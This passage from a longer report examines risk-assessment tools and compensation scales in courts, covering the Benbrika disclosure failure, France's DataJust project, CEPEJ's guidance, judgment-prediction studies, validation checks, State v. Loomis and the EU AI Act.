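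Benbrika then challenged the detention law itself. In 2021 a majority of the High Court upheld it, and four of the judges noted its safeguards, including this duty of disclosure. They could not have known that the government was not complying with that duty. Guardian Australia, in an article reproduced by the AI Incident Database, said the government had also withheld the report from its own experts and from New South Wales, which used VERA-2R in its applications.

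The report became known because Grant Donaldson, the Independent National Security Legislation Monitor, noticed it on Corner's web page in 2022 and used his legal powers to obtain it. Benbrika applied for a review of his detention the month after the report became public.

In December 2023 Justice Elizabeth Hollingworth replaced the detention order with one year of supervision. The government had by then asked for three years of supervision. Despite the report, she found that Benbrika still posed an unacceptable risk of radicalising others. She chose the shorter term partly so that the government would not benefit from having withheld evidence.

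In her reasons, published in June 2024, she called the non-disclosure "a serious interference with the administration of justice". A message in the department's files showed that somebody had asked the researchers to rewrite the report to make it more favourable to the department. Nobody can know whether the court would have refused detention in 2020 if it had seen the report. But Benbrika, and everybody else who faced such an application after May 2020, lost the chance to use the report to argue against detention.

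It happened again in a later case against him. 11 St James' *Attorney-General (Commonwealth) v Benbrika (No 2) [2025] VSC 223* (2025) describes two documents that the government disclosed only just before and during the trial. They were central to the risk assessments and undermined the evidence of the government's own psychiatrist. Two reviewers had disagreed about whether to disclose one of them, and the process did not require a third reviewer, so in practice a single lawyer decided.

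Donaldson recommended abolishing continuing detention. He doubted that anyone could validate predictions of terrorism, because so few people commit it, and thought that such a new field of research should not be a substantial part of the basis for imprisonment. His objection would also apply to a better questionnaire, unless its developers could find enough cases to test it.

Parliament has not followed his recommendation. The law on these orders was due to expire on 7 December 2026. In August the government introduced a bill that would make control orders, which restrict people in the community, its main method for managing offenders (Australian Government, 2026). The bill also extends continuing detention and supervision orders until December 2029, the opposition politician Julian Leeser told parliament (*Counter-Terrorism Legislation Amendment Bill 2026; Second Reading*, 2026). Sydney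 Criminal Lawyers reported on 20 November that a counter-terrorism bill, apparently this one, had passed (*Australian Government Passes Yet Another Swag of “Fascist-Ready” Counterterrorism Laws*, 2026).

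## Compensation scales computed from past judgments

The quality of a compensation scale depends on which judgments its makers collected and how they calculated figures from them, because no later event can prove the scale wrong.

### From judgments to a range

The makers of a scale collect judgments of one kind, extract the facts and the amounts awarded, calculate an average or fit a regression, and publish a typical figure with a range. *Standard humain ou standardisation algorithmique de l’évaluation du dommage corporel* (Petitprez and Bigot) describes algorithms that read past judgments and give a range for each head of injury, meaning each kind of loss, such as pain or disfigurement.

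Extracting the facts and amounts from judgments is difficult. *DataJust* (Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau, 2022) reviews the French justice ministry's attempt to do so between 2020 and 2022, in a project of the same name. The team looked in each judgment for the victim's characteristics, the accident, the injuries and their after-effects. For each head of injury, it also sought the sums that the victim claimed, the other side offered and the judge awarded. Six lawyers marked up judgments by hand to train a program to find these items, and people then corrected the results.

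The sum awarded can be lower than the value the judge put on the injury. Suppose that two victims have the same injury, which both judges value at €40,000. One victim was 25% to blame for the accident and receives €30,000. The other lost a 50% chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake and receives €20,000. A program that averages only the final sums will value the injury at €25,000. In such cases, the DataJust team entered the full value by hand or excluded the judgments.

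The makers of the scale must then choose which average to use. If five people with the same wrist fracture received €8,000, €9,000, €10,000, €12,000 and €41,000, the median is €10,000, but the mean is €16,000, which is more than four of the five received. The largest award may have gone to a pianist who could no longer work, so a scale for ordinary fractures should probably use the median.

A regression can take account of several facts at once. For a payment to a poorer spouse after divorce, it might produce this invented formula:

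payment = €5,000 + €2,000 × (years of marriage) + 12 × (monthly income gap).

For a 15-year marriage with an income gap of €1,500 a month, the formula gives €53,000. If half of past payments were within €12,000 of the formula's figure, the scale might show a range of €41,000 to €65,000. The other half would fall outside such a range, so a claim for €70,000 would not necessarily be unreasonable.

### Scales that do not come from judgments

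Some scales look much the same on paper but have a different origin. The French terminology adds to the confusion. A talk at a 2020 colloquium, published in Mission de recherche Droit et Justice's *Barémisation de la justice* (2022), discussed the differences between decision aids, scales, guidelines and reference tables.

France's dismissal scale, fixed by a government ordinance of September 2017, sets a legal minimum and maximum number of months' pay according to length of service. An employee dismissed without a valid reason after ten years' service generally gets between three and ten months' pay, though the minimum is lower for small firms. The limits do not apply to certain serious wrongs, such as harassment and discrimination. In 2022 the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, held that judges may not exceed the maximum, even if they think it too low in a particular case.

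A judge can award more than a computed scale indicates if the amount seems too low, but the legislature has to change a legal maximum that is too low. The legal scale also alters the data for any later computed scale. Awards since 2017 mostly lie between the legal limits because the ordinance requires it, so a regression on them would partly reproduce the ordinance's limits.

France's child maintenance table, introduced in 2010, took a third approach and started from estimates of what children cost their parents. For one child with ordinary visiting arrangements, it set maintenance at 13.5% of the paying parent's income above a protected minimum. With an income of €2,000 a month and a minimum of €650, the parent would pay €182 a month. Such a table depends on the estimates behind it rather than on the habits of past judges. The table is only advisory, and in 2013 the Court of Cassation overturned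 a judgment that had relied on it instead of the parents' means and the child's needs.

### Two regions with identical judges

CEPEJ, the Council of Europe's commission on courts, urged caution about computed scales in its 2018 Charter, mainly because an average means little unless one knows what caused the awards. Suppose judges in Regions A and B award the same amount for the same injury but see different cases, while judges in Region C are more generous. Average awards may differ across the three regions, but the averages alone don't show whether the cases or the judges caused the difference.

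| | Severe injury | Minor injury | Share of cases that are severe | Average award |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Region A | €50,000 | €10,000 | 80% | €42,000 |
| Region B | €50,000 | €10,000 | 20% | €18,000 |
| Region C | €60,000 | €15,000 | 20% | €24,000 |

The average award in Region A is more than twice that in Region B, although judges in the two regions behave alike. A scale built on regional averages would suggest €18,000 for a severe injury in Region B, which is €32,000 too little, and an amount €32,000 too high for a minor injury in Region A.

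CEPEJ attributes higher average awards in one area to the characteristics of the area and not to the behaviour of its judges. Region C shows a weakness in this wording. Its judges award more than those in Region A for both kinds of injury, yet their average award is far lower. Average awards alone therefore cannot show whether judges in different regions behave differently.

CEPEJ recommends compiling a relevant sample of decisions, for instance through surveys, before any calculation. In the example, a researcher might draw 200 severe and 200 minor cases from each region and have lawyers read the files. Comparing the severe cases across regions would show that courts in Regions A and B award similar amounts and those in Region C award more. Processing every judgment in the country would not show this unless the program recorded severity.

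The Charter also requires "all the causative factors" to be identified, including those that the judgments do not mention, which is a standard no scale could meet. How much a missing factor matters depends on what the scale is for. If an insurer uses the scale to predict the likely award, a missing factor mainly widens the range, which the insurer can tolerate. But a judge who uses it to find the right award needs it to include every factor that the law tells judges to consider, such as the victim's age, since a 20-year-old will live with a permanent injury for longer than a 70-year-old. The makers of a scale should therefore start from the legally relevant facts and check that they have recorded each one.

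### Cases and reasons that are missing

Most claims never reach judgment, and those that do are unusual. Suppose that 100 people have similar injuries. Eighty settle for an average of €10,000, and the other 20, whose cases are more complicated, go to court and win an average of €16,000. A scale based on judgments will give €16,000, while the average for all 100 people is €11,200.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. An insurer that expects to lose badly may settle the strongest claims generously and in private, leaving weaker ones for the courts. Victims who need money quickly may settle for less than a judge would have awarded, in which case judgments are the better guide to what their injuries were worth. Without data on settlements, nobody can tell which of these effects is larger.

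Publication further limits which judgments are available. A database of only appeal decisions leaves out every award that both sides accepted. Designers may also discard awkward judgments, such as those with little reasoning, because they contain little that a program can use. CEPEJ calls this "data-snooping". If judges write short reasons mainly in small cases, discarding those judgments will raise the scale.

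The judgments that remain often do not explain the amount. A judge may describe the injury and then simply state that €15,000 is fair compensation. The Direction des affaires civiles et du sceau reports that some French judgments did not give the victim's date of birth, and others did not state when the victim's condition had stabilised or how medical experts had rated the injury. Some awards also covered losses that were not on the standard French list, such as the shock of suffering a medical complication that no doctor had warned of.

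Law and prices change as well. France introduced a new maximum for dismissal awards in 2017, so older awards above it no longer showed what employees could get. An injury award of €20,000 from a year when prices were 25% lower than today's is equivalent to about €26,700 now. Correcting for inflation is simple, but a change in the law may leave the makers of a scale with very few usable judgments.

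The parties can argue about these faults only if they know how the scale was built. CEPEJ wants them to be told how many decisions the scale draws on, where those decisions came from, how representative they are, and how they are distributed by criteria such as economic and social context. It would also help to tell them how many claims settled, if that number is known.

### A scale that confirms itself

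Once judges use a scale, their awards become the data for its next edition. Suppose judges would award €12,000 on average for an injury without a scale, but the first scale suggests €10,000. If each judge gives 80% weight to the scale and 20% to their own view, the average award will be €10,400.

| Edition | Figure in the scale | Average award by judges who use it |
|---|---|---|
| First | €10,000 | €10,400 |
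| Second | €10,400 | €10,720 |
| Third | €10,720 | €10,976 |

After three editions of the scale, awards are still more than €1,000 below what the judges would have chosen without it. If the judges followed the scale completely, each new edition would be the same as the last.

The scale will also look very accurate. In the first year, the average award is only €400 from the scale's figure, although the average of the judges' own views is €2,000 from it. If those views have a standard deviation of €3,000, the awards have a standard deviation of €600, so the published range will shrink to a fifth of its former width. A reader might take the narrow range as proof that judges independently agree.

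CEPEJ calls this the "performative effect" and notes that such scales may come to represent only themselves. In Italy, judges in Milan developed tables for injury awards, and in 2011 the Court of Cassation made them the reference for the whole country, so any average of later Italian awards would largely reproduce the Milan tables. Since March 2025 a national table set by decree has covered serious injuries from road accidents and medical malpractice.

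To solve this problem, the makers need some figures that the scale has not influenced, not just more judgments. They could ask a sample of judges to write down an amount before consulting the scale, much as Lord Justice MacDermott advised in Northern Ireland, and keep those amounts for the next edition. They could also have the legislature or a committee review the general level of awards from time to time, since statistics cannot determine what pain is worth.

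### Do scales make awards more equal?

The best argument for scales is that without them the amount depends too much on which judge hears the case. There is good evidence that judges' awards are easily swayed. Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, gave American federal magistrate judges a description of a serious road accident and asked how much they would award. Some of the judges first had to rule on a plainly hopeless argument that the claim was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal case. They awarded $882,000 on average, 29% less than the others' average of $1,249,000, apparently because they had seen the irrelevant $75,000 figure.

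*Reducing Variability in Civil Jury Awards* (Saks et al., 1997) found that mock jurors' awards for pain and suffering varied less when they saw a range of earlier awards or some examples. A cap, however, made awards for minor injuries larger and more varied, probably because some jurors treated the maximum as a hint about what an injury might be worth. The participants were not judges, who have more experience with damages, but the result suggests that showing a range is safer than showing a single high figure.

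The experiment with the magistrate judges supports both sides. If an irrelevant $75,000 can pull awards down, so can a scale that is set too low. Suppose five judges would give the same victim €8,000, €10,000, €12,000, €14,000 and €16,000, and a scale moves each award halfway towards its figure. With a scale at €12,000, the awards run from €10,000 to €14,000, and the average stays at €12,000. With a scale at €8,000, they run from €8,000 to €12,000. The awards are equally consistent in both cases, but the victim receives €2,000 less on average in the second.

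When awards vary less, that is evidence of consistency, not of fairness. Consistency is good only where the cases are alike, and a scale can lead a judge to ignore something that made a case different. CEPEJ's 2018 Charter calls scales a powerful tool for harmonising case law, but *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by CEPEJ's advisory board on AI, lists "increased conformity of case law" among the risks of AI in courts. It recommends recent, representative training data annotated by experts from several disciplines.

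A French trial of software meant to reduce variation in awards failed in 2017. For three months, judges at the appeal courts of Douai and Rennes tested a commercial program that analysed decisions from all French appeal courts. It showed the sums that the two courts had awarded and how much awards for similar claims differed from place to place. The judges already had free access to the decisions. CEPEJ reports that the courts, the ministry and the company debated the results, and that the conclusion was that the tested version added nothing to the judges' work. Some of its results were absurd because it mistook words that merely appeared in the reasoning for the reasons that had decided the case. Xavier Ronsin, the president of the Rennes court, helped to prepare the CEPEJ study that describes the trial, so the account is first-hand but not independent.

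### DataJust

DataJust was an attempt by the French justice ministry to build an official scale. In March 2017 the ministry published a plan to reform civil liability, which included an indicative scale for injury awards. The scale was meant to be free for victims, insurers, lawyers and judges, and to make awards more consistent. *Décret n° 2020-356 du 27 mars 2020* (Journal officiel, 2020) authorised the ministry to process personal data from judgments for two years to develop an algorithm. The algorithm was meant to produce the scale, help evaluate liability policy, and inform parties and judges.

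The decree appeared during the first Covid lockdown, which made some lawyers suspicious. In an answer published by the Assemblée nationale, the ministry said the timing had depended only on the Conseil d'État, the top administrative court, which also reviews draft decrees. In the same answer, it described the aim more cautiously, as finding out whether a scale was possible for losses such as suffering and disfigurement.

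The data were appeal decisions made by civil and administrative courts from 2017 to 2019. They covered injuries, doctors' opinions, jobs, finances and criminal convictions. ActuIA quotes Sophie Ferry of the National Bar Council, who did not oppose the project in principle but objected that it lacked guarantees for individuals and that the bar had not been involved.

La Quadrature du Net, a digital-rights association, asked the Conseil d'État in August 2020 to annul the decree. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en réplique* (2021) sets out its main arguments:

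- the purposes were too vague for data-protection law;
- the ministry was collecting more personal data than it could justify;
- the courts had built their databases so that judges could look up case law, which was incompatible with feeding the decisions to an algorithm.

The ministry replied that it would learn which data the algorithm needed during development, and would then pseudonymise the rest. The association took this as an admission that the ministry did not yet know whether the data were necessary. The ministry had a real difficulty, because nobody can be sure which facts explain an award before analysing some awards. But a small pilot sample could have answered much of the question with far fewer people's data, and CEPEJ's reasoning on samples would also support using one.

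The Conseil d'État rejected the challenge on 30 December 2021. On 13 January 2022, when the authorisation had little more than two months left, the ministry decided to abandon the project because of the complexity of the work, according to a report in the magazine Acteurs publics relayed by ActuIA. According to the same report, missing first-instance judgments biased the data, and preventing bias in the algorithm would have taken too many resources.

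In *Justice prédictive DataJust*, a written question to the justice minister, Hetzel (2022) asked why the project had ended, what it had cost and what would happen to the data. The question lapsed unanswered when Hetzel's term as a deputy ended on 21 June 2022. That same day, ministry officials presented their review of the project to specialists in injury law. They concluded that the work still needed a great deal of human supervision, that the number of decisions was limited while each contained very many relevant facts, and that existing techniques could not guarantee fully reliable results.

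Even a set of several thousand decisions may contain only a few comparable to a given case. French experts rate a victim's suffering from 1 to 7. Combining these seven ratings with ten types of injury and five age bands gives 350 categories. If the ministry had 3,000 usable decisions, each category would contain fewer than nine on average, or about four if half of the judgments omitted the victim's age. A regression can use decisions from one category to help estimate awards in another, but only by assuming, for example, that age affects awards in the same way for every injury.

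Full reliability was a harsh standard, since no guidelines written by judges could meet it either. Language models have become much better at finding facts in long documents since 2022, so a new attempt would need less manual work. But they can't recover a date of birth that the judge never wrote down or the amount of a private settlement.

### Predicting judgments from their own text

Other researchers try to predict who will win. In *Predicting judicial decisions of the European Court of Human Rights* (2016), Aletras and colleagues trained a program on 584 of that court's judgments, half of which found a violation of the European Convention on Human Rights. The program predicted the right outcome in 79% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

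The program analysed parts of the published judgments because the documents the applicants had sent to the court were not available. A judgment is written to explain a decision, and its writers can leave out facts that turned out not to matter. Aletras and colleagues acknowledged using this text as a rough substitute for the applications. CEPEJ concludes that the program matched groups of words to existing decisions and could not predict an outcome from an applicant's own account. Vasileios Lampos, one of the two experts who prepared CEPEJ's study, had also co-written the 2016 paper.

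The same problem would affect a model of injury awards. If a judgment describes the victim's pain as "exceptionally severe", the phrase will help a program guess that the award was high. But a victim's lawyer may use the phrase in every claim, so it would be almost useless for predicting the award before the trial.

The 584 cases had also passed a strict selection. In 2017 the court rejected or struck out about 70,000 applications without a judgment on their merits. A new applicant mainly needs to know whether the court will consider the case at all, but a program trained only on judgments has no examples of applications rejected before that stage.

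In a 2020 study of nine articles of the European Convention on Human Rights, Medvedeva and colleagues reported that their program predicted judgments with an average accuracy of 75%. When they trained it on older cases and tested it on later ones, its accuracy fell to between 58% and 68%. A program given only the judges' surnames was right 65% of the time, which shows that a program can score well without any information about what happened to the applicant. The surname result does not prove that the judges were biased, because particular groups of judges may handle cases from particular countries.

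In later work, Medvedeva and colleagues separated three tasks that researchers often call "prediction".

| Task | What the program reads |
|---|---|
| Identifying the outcome | The whole judgment, including the verdict |
| Categorising judgments by outcome | The judgment without the verdict |
| Forecasting the outcome | Only documents that existed before the decision |

Only forecasting would help someone decide whether to sue. In 2023 Medvedeva and McBride surveyed more than 150 papers on predicting judgments and found that only about 7% actually predicted them. Buyers of prediction software should therefore ask how accurate it is when it uses only documents filed before the decision and is tested on cases later than any in its training data.

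### What lawyers in six countries think

Surveys of legal professionals measure whether people would accept such tools. *AI and digital justice in EU labor law* (Molinari and Giacalone, January 2026) reports a survey of 537 people in Belgium, Croatia, the Czech Republic, Estonia, Italy and Lithuania about disputes over redundancy, where an employer dismisses staff for economic reasons. Respondents answered on a five-point scale, which the researchers converted to scores out of 10. The table shows average support for predictive tools in court decisions.

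| Country | All respondents | Lawyers only |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia | 6.0 | 5.6 |
| Lithuania | 5.8 | 6.0 |
| Croatia | 5.5 | 5.2 |
| Czech Republic | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Italy | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| Belgium | 4.3 | 4.4 |

The national averages have the same weakness as those of the two regions. Lawyers made up 82% of the respondents in Lithuania and 23% in Estonia, and when only lawyers are counted, Estonia drops from first place to third. The mix of professions does not fully explain the low support in Italy and Belgium, because their lawyers were also more sceptical than those in the other countries. Some groups were tiny, with 11 lawyers in Estonia and three judges in Lithuania. Molinari and Giacalone call the figures indicative, not representative.

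Many respondents also knew little about what they were rating. In Belgium, average familiarity with predictive tools was 2.4 out of 10, and in the Czech Republic even the best-informed group reached only 2.5. The survey did not test a tool, so it is not evidence that anyone can predict the result of a redundancy dispute.

The researchers' project is now developing a chatbot to guide workers and employers towards negotiation, mediation or a lawsuit, with a pilot planned in three countries. They warn that European rules on collective redundancies leave the thresholds, time limits and consequences of mistakes largely to national law, so identical job cuts can raise different legal questions in Italy and Estonia. A dismissal scale has the same limitation, so awards from one country cannot simply fill gaps in another's data, even if the workers and their losses are alike.

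## Tests and legal duties before a court relies on a tool

Feasible tests would have revealed most of the failures described so far before a court saw any scores. The order of the tests matters, because checking a tool's software is of little use if the tool predicts the wrong event. The sequence below combines precautions from earlier sections. No law prescribes it, and a court could reasonably set stricter limits.

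### Seven checks in order

| Check | What the agency submits | Who checks it | What should stop use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose and outcome | The decision that the score will inform, the recorded event, the follow-up period, the cut-off and the ratio of harms it implies | Judges, prosecutors and defence lawyers | The event does not fit the decision, or nobody will defend the ratio |
| Local validation | An error table and AUC for local cases later than any used in development, and the number of people with no outcome | Researchers who work for neither the developer nor the agency | The tool is no more useful than giving everybody the same rating |
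| Calibration by group | Predicted and observed rates by sex, ethnicity, age and police area | The same researchers | A group's observed rate clearly differs from the predicted one |
| Software | Test cases worked out by hand from the formula | A programmer who did not write the program | Any result differs |
| Effect on decisions | A trial in which chance determines which cases come with a score | Outside evaluators | Detention rises without any benefit, or the score changes decisions it was not meant to inform |
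| Monitoring | Regular counts of scores, overrides, outcomes and corrected errors | A named official, reporting to a body that can suspend the tool | Outcomes leave a range that the agency set in advance |
| Withdrawal date | A date, and a procedure to replace the tool | The court's leadership | The date passes without a new validation |

The trial comes late in the sequence because it exposes real defendants to the score. The withdrawal date takes effect last, but the agency should set that date before launch, when its work does not yet depend on the tool. In its report on OXREC, the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thought suspending the tool would be logical if the Dutch probation service could not repair it quickly, but noted the service's warning that a suspension would badly disrupt its work. An agency with a tested replacement procedure would find it easier to stop using a tool.

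### Two standards from medicine

Medical researchers have written detailed standards for validation studies. TRIPOD+AI covers what a study of a prediction model should report, and PROBAST+AI helps readers judge whether to trust the results.

The original TRIPOD checklist appeared in 2015 with 22 items. According to *Protocol for development of a reporting guideline (TRIPOD-AI)*, reviewers had found that many studies left out essential information, such as the target population or the content of the model. Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024) updated the guidance in *TRIPOD+AI statement* to cover machine learning as well as regression. A study can follow the guidance fully and still report that a tool predicts badly, so a court should require compliance before considering a study but should not treat it as a reason to adopt the tool.

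PROBAST+AI has 34 questions, 16 about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it. The questions cover four areas: participants and data sources, predictors, outcome, and analysis (*Traditional statistics and artificial intelligence-based prognostic models for predicting type 2 diabetes*, a review that applies PROBAST+AI). A bad rating in one area is enough to make the overall rating bad (*Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*).

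Some of PROBAST+AI's requirements concern mistakes that a court would probably not notice by itself. *Machine Learning for Live-Birth Prediction After IVF/ICSI From Structured Clinical Data* (2026) describes four of them.

- Developers who rebalance their data must recalibrate the model and test it on data they have not rebalanced. If 10% of people are violent and a developer copies their records until they make up half of the data, a predicted risk of 50% really means about 10%.
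- No information may leak from the training data into the test data. A man whom a prison released twice could appear in both, and a flexible model might in effect recognise him.
- Researchers who test a model by repeatedly resampling their data must repeat every step of its development each time, including the choice of items.
- The results must include calibration and net benefit as well as a measure of ranking such as the AUC.

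Net benefit measures whether using a tool at a given cut-off is better than treating everybody alike. If c is the cut-off, expressed as a probability, then

net benefit = (correct flags − wrong flags × c / (1 − c)) / number of people.

The fraction c / (1 − c) is the harm of a wrong flag relative to a missed reoffender. In the error table at the start, the tool correctly flagged 180 of 1,000 people and wrongly flagged 210. With a cut-off (c) of 40%, its net benefit is (180 − 210 × 0.67) / 1,000 = 0.04, which is as good as finding 40 reoffenders without wrongly flagging anybody. Rating nobody high risk always has a net benefit of zero. If the court thought the two errors equally bad, c would be 50%, and the same flags would have a net benefit of −0.03. The court would then do better without the tool, although the tool's AUC would be unchanged.

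Researchers who predict violence often ignore these standards. Kozhevnikova and colleagues found that only eight of the 38 machine learning studies they reviewed reported calibration. Only six had both a computer scientist and a specialist in mental health or justice among their leading authors.

### CEPEJ's questionnaire

CEPEJ's assessment tool, revised in June 2025, suits court administrators better because it covers buying and running a system as well as building one. Court managers answer 29 questions before they acquire or develop an AI system, and can answer them again when they update it. They may ask suppliers to fill in the form as part of a bid. CEPEJ recommends that a supervisory group then discuss the answers.

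The form advises managers to reconsider deploying the system if they give certain answers, such as that the problem or the context of use is not clearly defined, that a discriminatory bias was found and nothing was done about it, or that there is no safeguard against changes to the court data used for training. It gives the same advice if outsiders cannot audit the source code or the training data and this is likely to make a trial unfair.

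The questionnaire covers purpose and secrecy well but accuracy poorly. One question is whether the system is likely to give wrong or misleading results, but a manager who answers "yes" only has to indicate a remedy, such as advice to users. No question covers the tool's error rates on local cases, and none requires a date for withdrawal. A program that gave defendants random scores could pass without any recommendation to reconsider, because it could have a clear purpose, public code and no bias between groups.

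For systems used in decisions about imprisonment, CEPEJ asks on its form whether the system encourages release and alternatives to prison. The question is unusual because it makes the direction of the errors a matter of policy, but answering "no" has no consequence. CEPEJ also accepts a bias audit by the supplier, which is a weak safeguard because developers tend to report better results for their own tools than other researchers do.

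### An invented tool

Suppose a county wants a tool to help decide which released defendants must report to an officer every week. The county's purpose statement names a missed court date before trial as the outcome to predict and sets the cut-off at a predicted risk of 30%. This cut-off implies that failing to supervise someone who then misses court is 2.3 times as bad as supervising someone needlessly. The judges and lawyers accept that ratio.

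Outside researchers test the tool on 2,000 defendants whom the county released after the development data ended.

| | Rated high risk | Not rated high risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 180 | 220 | 400 |
| Attended | 320 | 1,280 | 1,600 |
| Total | 500 | 1,500 | 2,000 |

The net benefit is (180 − 320 × 0.43) / 2,000, or about 0.02, a small gain over supervising nobody. Supervising everybody would have a net benefit of −0.14. The data lack outcomes for people whom judges detained, but this matters less than it would for a tool that informs detention, because this tool will apply only to released defendants.

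The tool predicted 72 missed court dates among the 400 women, but only 48 occurred. Its average prediction for them was 18%, while their true rate is probably between 9% and 16% by Wilson's formula. The tool still looks perfectly calibrated overall, because it predicted 400 missed dates in total and the records show 400. The county therefore has to stop and correct the women's scores, if the law allows it to use sex for this purpose, and test the correction on new cases.

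Next, a programmer works out 20 cases by hand. One result differs because the software still counts people as under 25 on their 25th birthday. The county fixes the fault and reruns all 20 cases.

In the trial, judges see scores in a randomly chosen portion of 2,500 new cases. They detain 25% of defendants when they see scores and 20% when they do not, a difference with a margin of error of about three percentage points. Released defendants miss court dates about equally often in both groups. Judges are apparently using a score meant for supervision to decide whom to jail, which none of the accuracy tests could have revealed. The county could give the score only to the supervising officer, after the judge has decided on release, and repeat the trial.

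If the tool passes, the county starts monitoring it. With 1,000 releases every six months, the county expects about 200 missed court dates and sets limits of 160 and 240. If the tool is still accurate, chance alone will take the count outside these limits less than once in 500 periods. A count below 160 might also mean that weekly reporting reduces missed dates. Before lowering anyone's score, the county should compare defendants just above the cut-off, who have to report, with those just below it, who do not. After three years, the software stops showing scores unless somebody has filed a new validation.

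A small court could not run this trial alone, but several courts could pool their cases. They would still need to check the software in each court separately.

### State v. Loomis

American law requires much less than this. The best-known ruling concerns Eric Loomis, whom Wisconsin prosecutors charged in 2013 over a drive-by shooting. He denied taking part, but pleaded guilty to trying to flee a traffic officer and to driving a car without its owner's consent. The judge cited his high COMPAS scores among the reasons for refusing probation and sentenced him to six years in prison.

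Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. The tool's maker treated the weights as a trade secret, so he could not test whether his scores were accurate. He also objected that the scores described groups rather than him as an individual, and that COMPAS took his sex into account.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld Loomis's sentence because he could check his own answers and the public records that COMPAS used, and because the judge had other reasons for the sentence. The court also ruled that judges may not use the scores to determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether a person can live safely in the community under supervision. The judge must give independent reasons for the sentence.

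Any report that presents COMPAS scores to a sentencing judge must also contain five warnings:

- the company's claim of trade secrecy has prevented disclosure of how it calculates the scores;
- the scores rely on group data and cannot identify a particular high-risk individual;
- COMPAS uses a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin;
- some studies have questioned whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk;
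- its developers designed it for the prison and probation authorities' decisions after sentencing.

The court's answer on secrecy is incomplete. A defendant can confirm that he has three prior arrests without learning how much they raised his score. Two equally accurate formulas can put him on opposite sides of the cut-off even when all the information about him is correct (see the section on weights). He would need to know the weights to object to that difference.

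A 2017 comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argued that the warnings would do little to make judges sceptical, because they do not convey how strong the criticisms of the tools are, many judges lack the training to evaluate a tool, and judges are under pressure to use one. The experiment by Lin and colleagues, whose participants ignored repeated reminders of how rare violence was, supports this only indirectly, since the participants were not judges and the warnings were different.

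The third and fifth warnings concern missing local validation and a different intended use. Both are reasons to stop and test the tool, but the Wisconsin court only required the report to mention them. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union regulates these tools more directly through its AI Act, adopted in 2024. The Act bans AI systems that predict whether a person will commit a crime solely by profiling them or assessing their personality. Profiling here means using software to evaluate a person from personal data. Tools that support a human assessment of reoffending risk can fall outside the ban, but they count as "high-risk" if police, prosecutors, probation services or similar authorities use them.

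The Act sets requirements for high-risk systems on risk management, data quality, documentation, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy. It does not set a minimum AUC or a maximum error rate, so somebody still has to decide what level of accuracy is sufficient.

The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid thought that at first sight OXREC met the definition of a banned system. It placed OXREC in the high-risk category, which is permitted, because an officer makes the final assessment and does not rely only on profiling. That reasoning depends on officers forming their own view. But the Inspectorate cites a university study which found that OXREC influenced officers' final ratings of the risk of violence more than any other factor.

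The Act has a separate high-risk entry for AI systems that help judges research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a case. This would probably include software that suggests an amount of damages to a judge, but probably not the same software used by an insurer, because the entry covers courts and bodies that resolve disputes, not the parties. A printed book such as the Judicial College guidelines isn't an AI system, even if it has more influence on awards.

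The main duties should have applied from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them that July.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predictions based solely on profiling; a duty to promote staff's understanding of AI |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for reoffending tools and systems that assist judges |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for public authorities to bring older high-risk systems into compliance |

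Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The transitional rule could lead agencies to delay updating the tools that most need it. A system already in use before December 2027 does not have to comply until 2030 unless its design changes significantly. If re-estimating a tool's weights counts as a significant change, an agency that does so in 2028 will have to meet the full duties immediately instead of in 2030.

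The amendments also weakened the duty on staff training. Agencies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but need not guarantee any particular level. But the amendments make calibration by group easier. An agency that uses a high-risk system may now process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias if other data won't suffice and strict safeguards are in place. It can therefore check a tool's results for ethnic minorities without making ethnicity an item in the tool. The new provision doesn't oblige agencies that only use a system to run such checks.

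### Is a points table artificial intelligence?

These duties apply only if the tool is an "AI system". The Act defines this as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions. Under the definition, such a system "may" also adapt after deployment.

The Dutch probation service argued that OXREC was not AI because it does not keep learning. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid answered that the word "may" in the legal definition makes adaptation optional. It found that OXREC met the requirement of inference because its weights were calculated by computer from records of Swedish prisoners and whether they later reoffended, using Cox regression, a statistical technique from the 1970s. The Inspectorate concluded that STATIC-99R, STABLE-2007 and ACUTE-2007, the service's three tools for sexual offences, were not AI because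 people had devised their scoring rules.

Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues (2026), in *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening?*, agree with the Inspectorate that a system need not keep learning to count as AI, but think it was too confident about the rest of its analysis. The case against calling OXREC AI is that people fixed its structure in advance by choosing the items and deciding that each would count separately. The computer only estimated the weights. Training a neural network, by contrast, might reveal that young defendants with many convictions form a special group, without anyone having specified this.

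However, they find this distinction unreliable. Naive Bayes, a method common in spam filters, also only estimates weights within a fixed structure, yet computer scientists routinely call it machine learning. A criminologist might call a similar method statistics. They suggest that purpose is a better guide, because classical statistics is mainly used to explain relationships, while machine learning is mainly used to predict new cases, which is OXREC's purpose.

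Bijlsma and colleagues also reject the distinction between OXREC and the other three tools. To them, the exception for rules made by people seems to cover simple operations, such as searching a database for last month's customers, whereas the sex-offence tools are based on statistical research. The Inspectorate's own report supports them, since it explains that the developers of STATIC-99R's predecessors identified the factors most closely associated with sexual reoffending and gave those factors points. If so, data helped to determine the rules.

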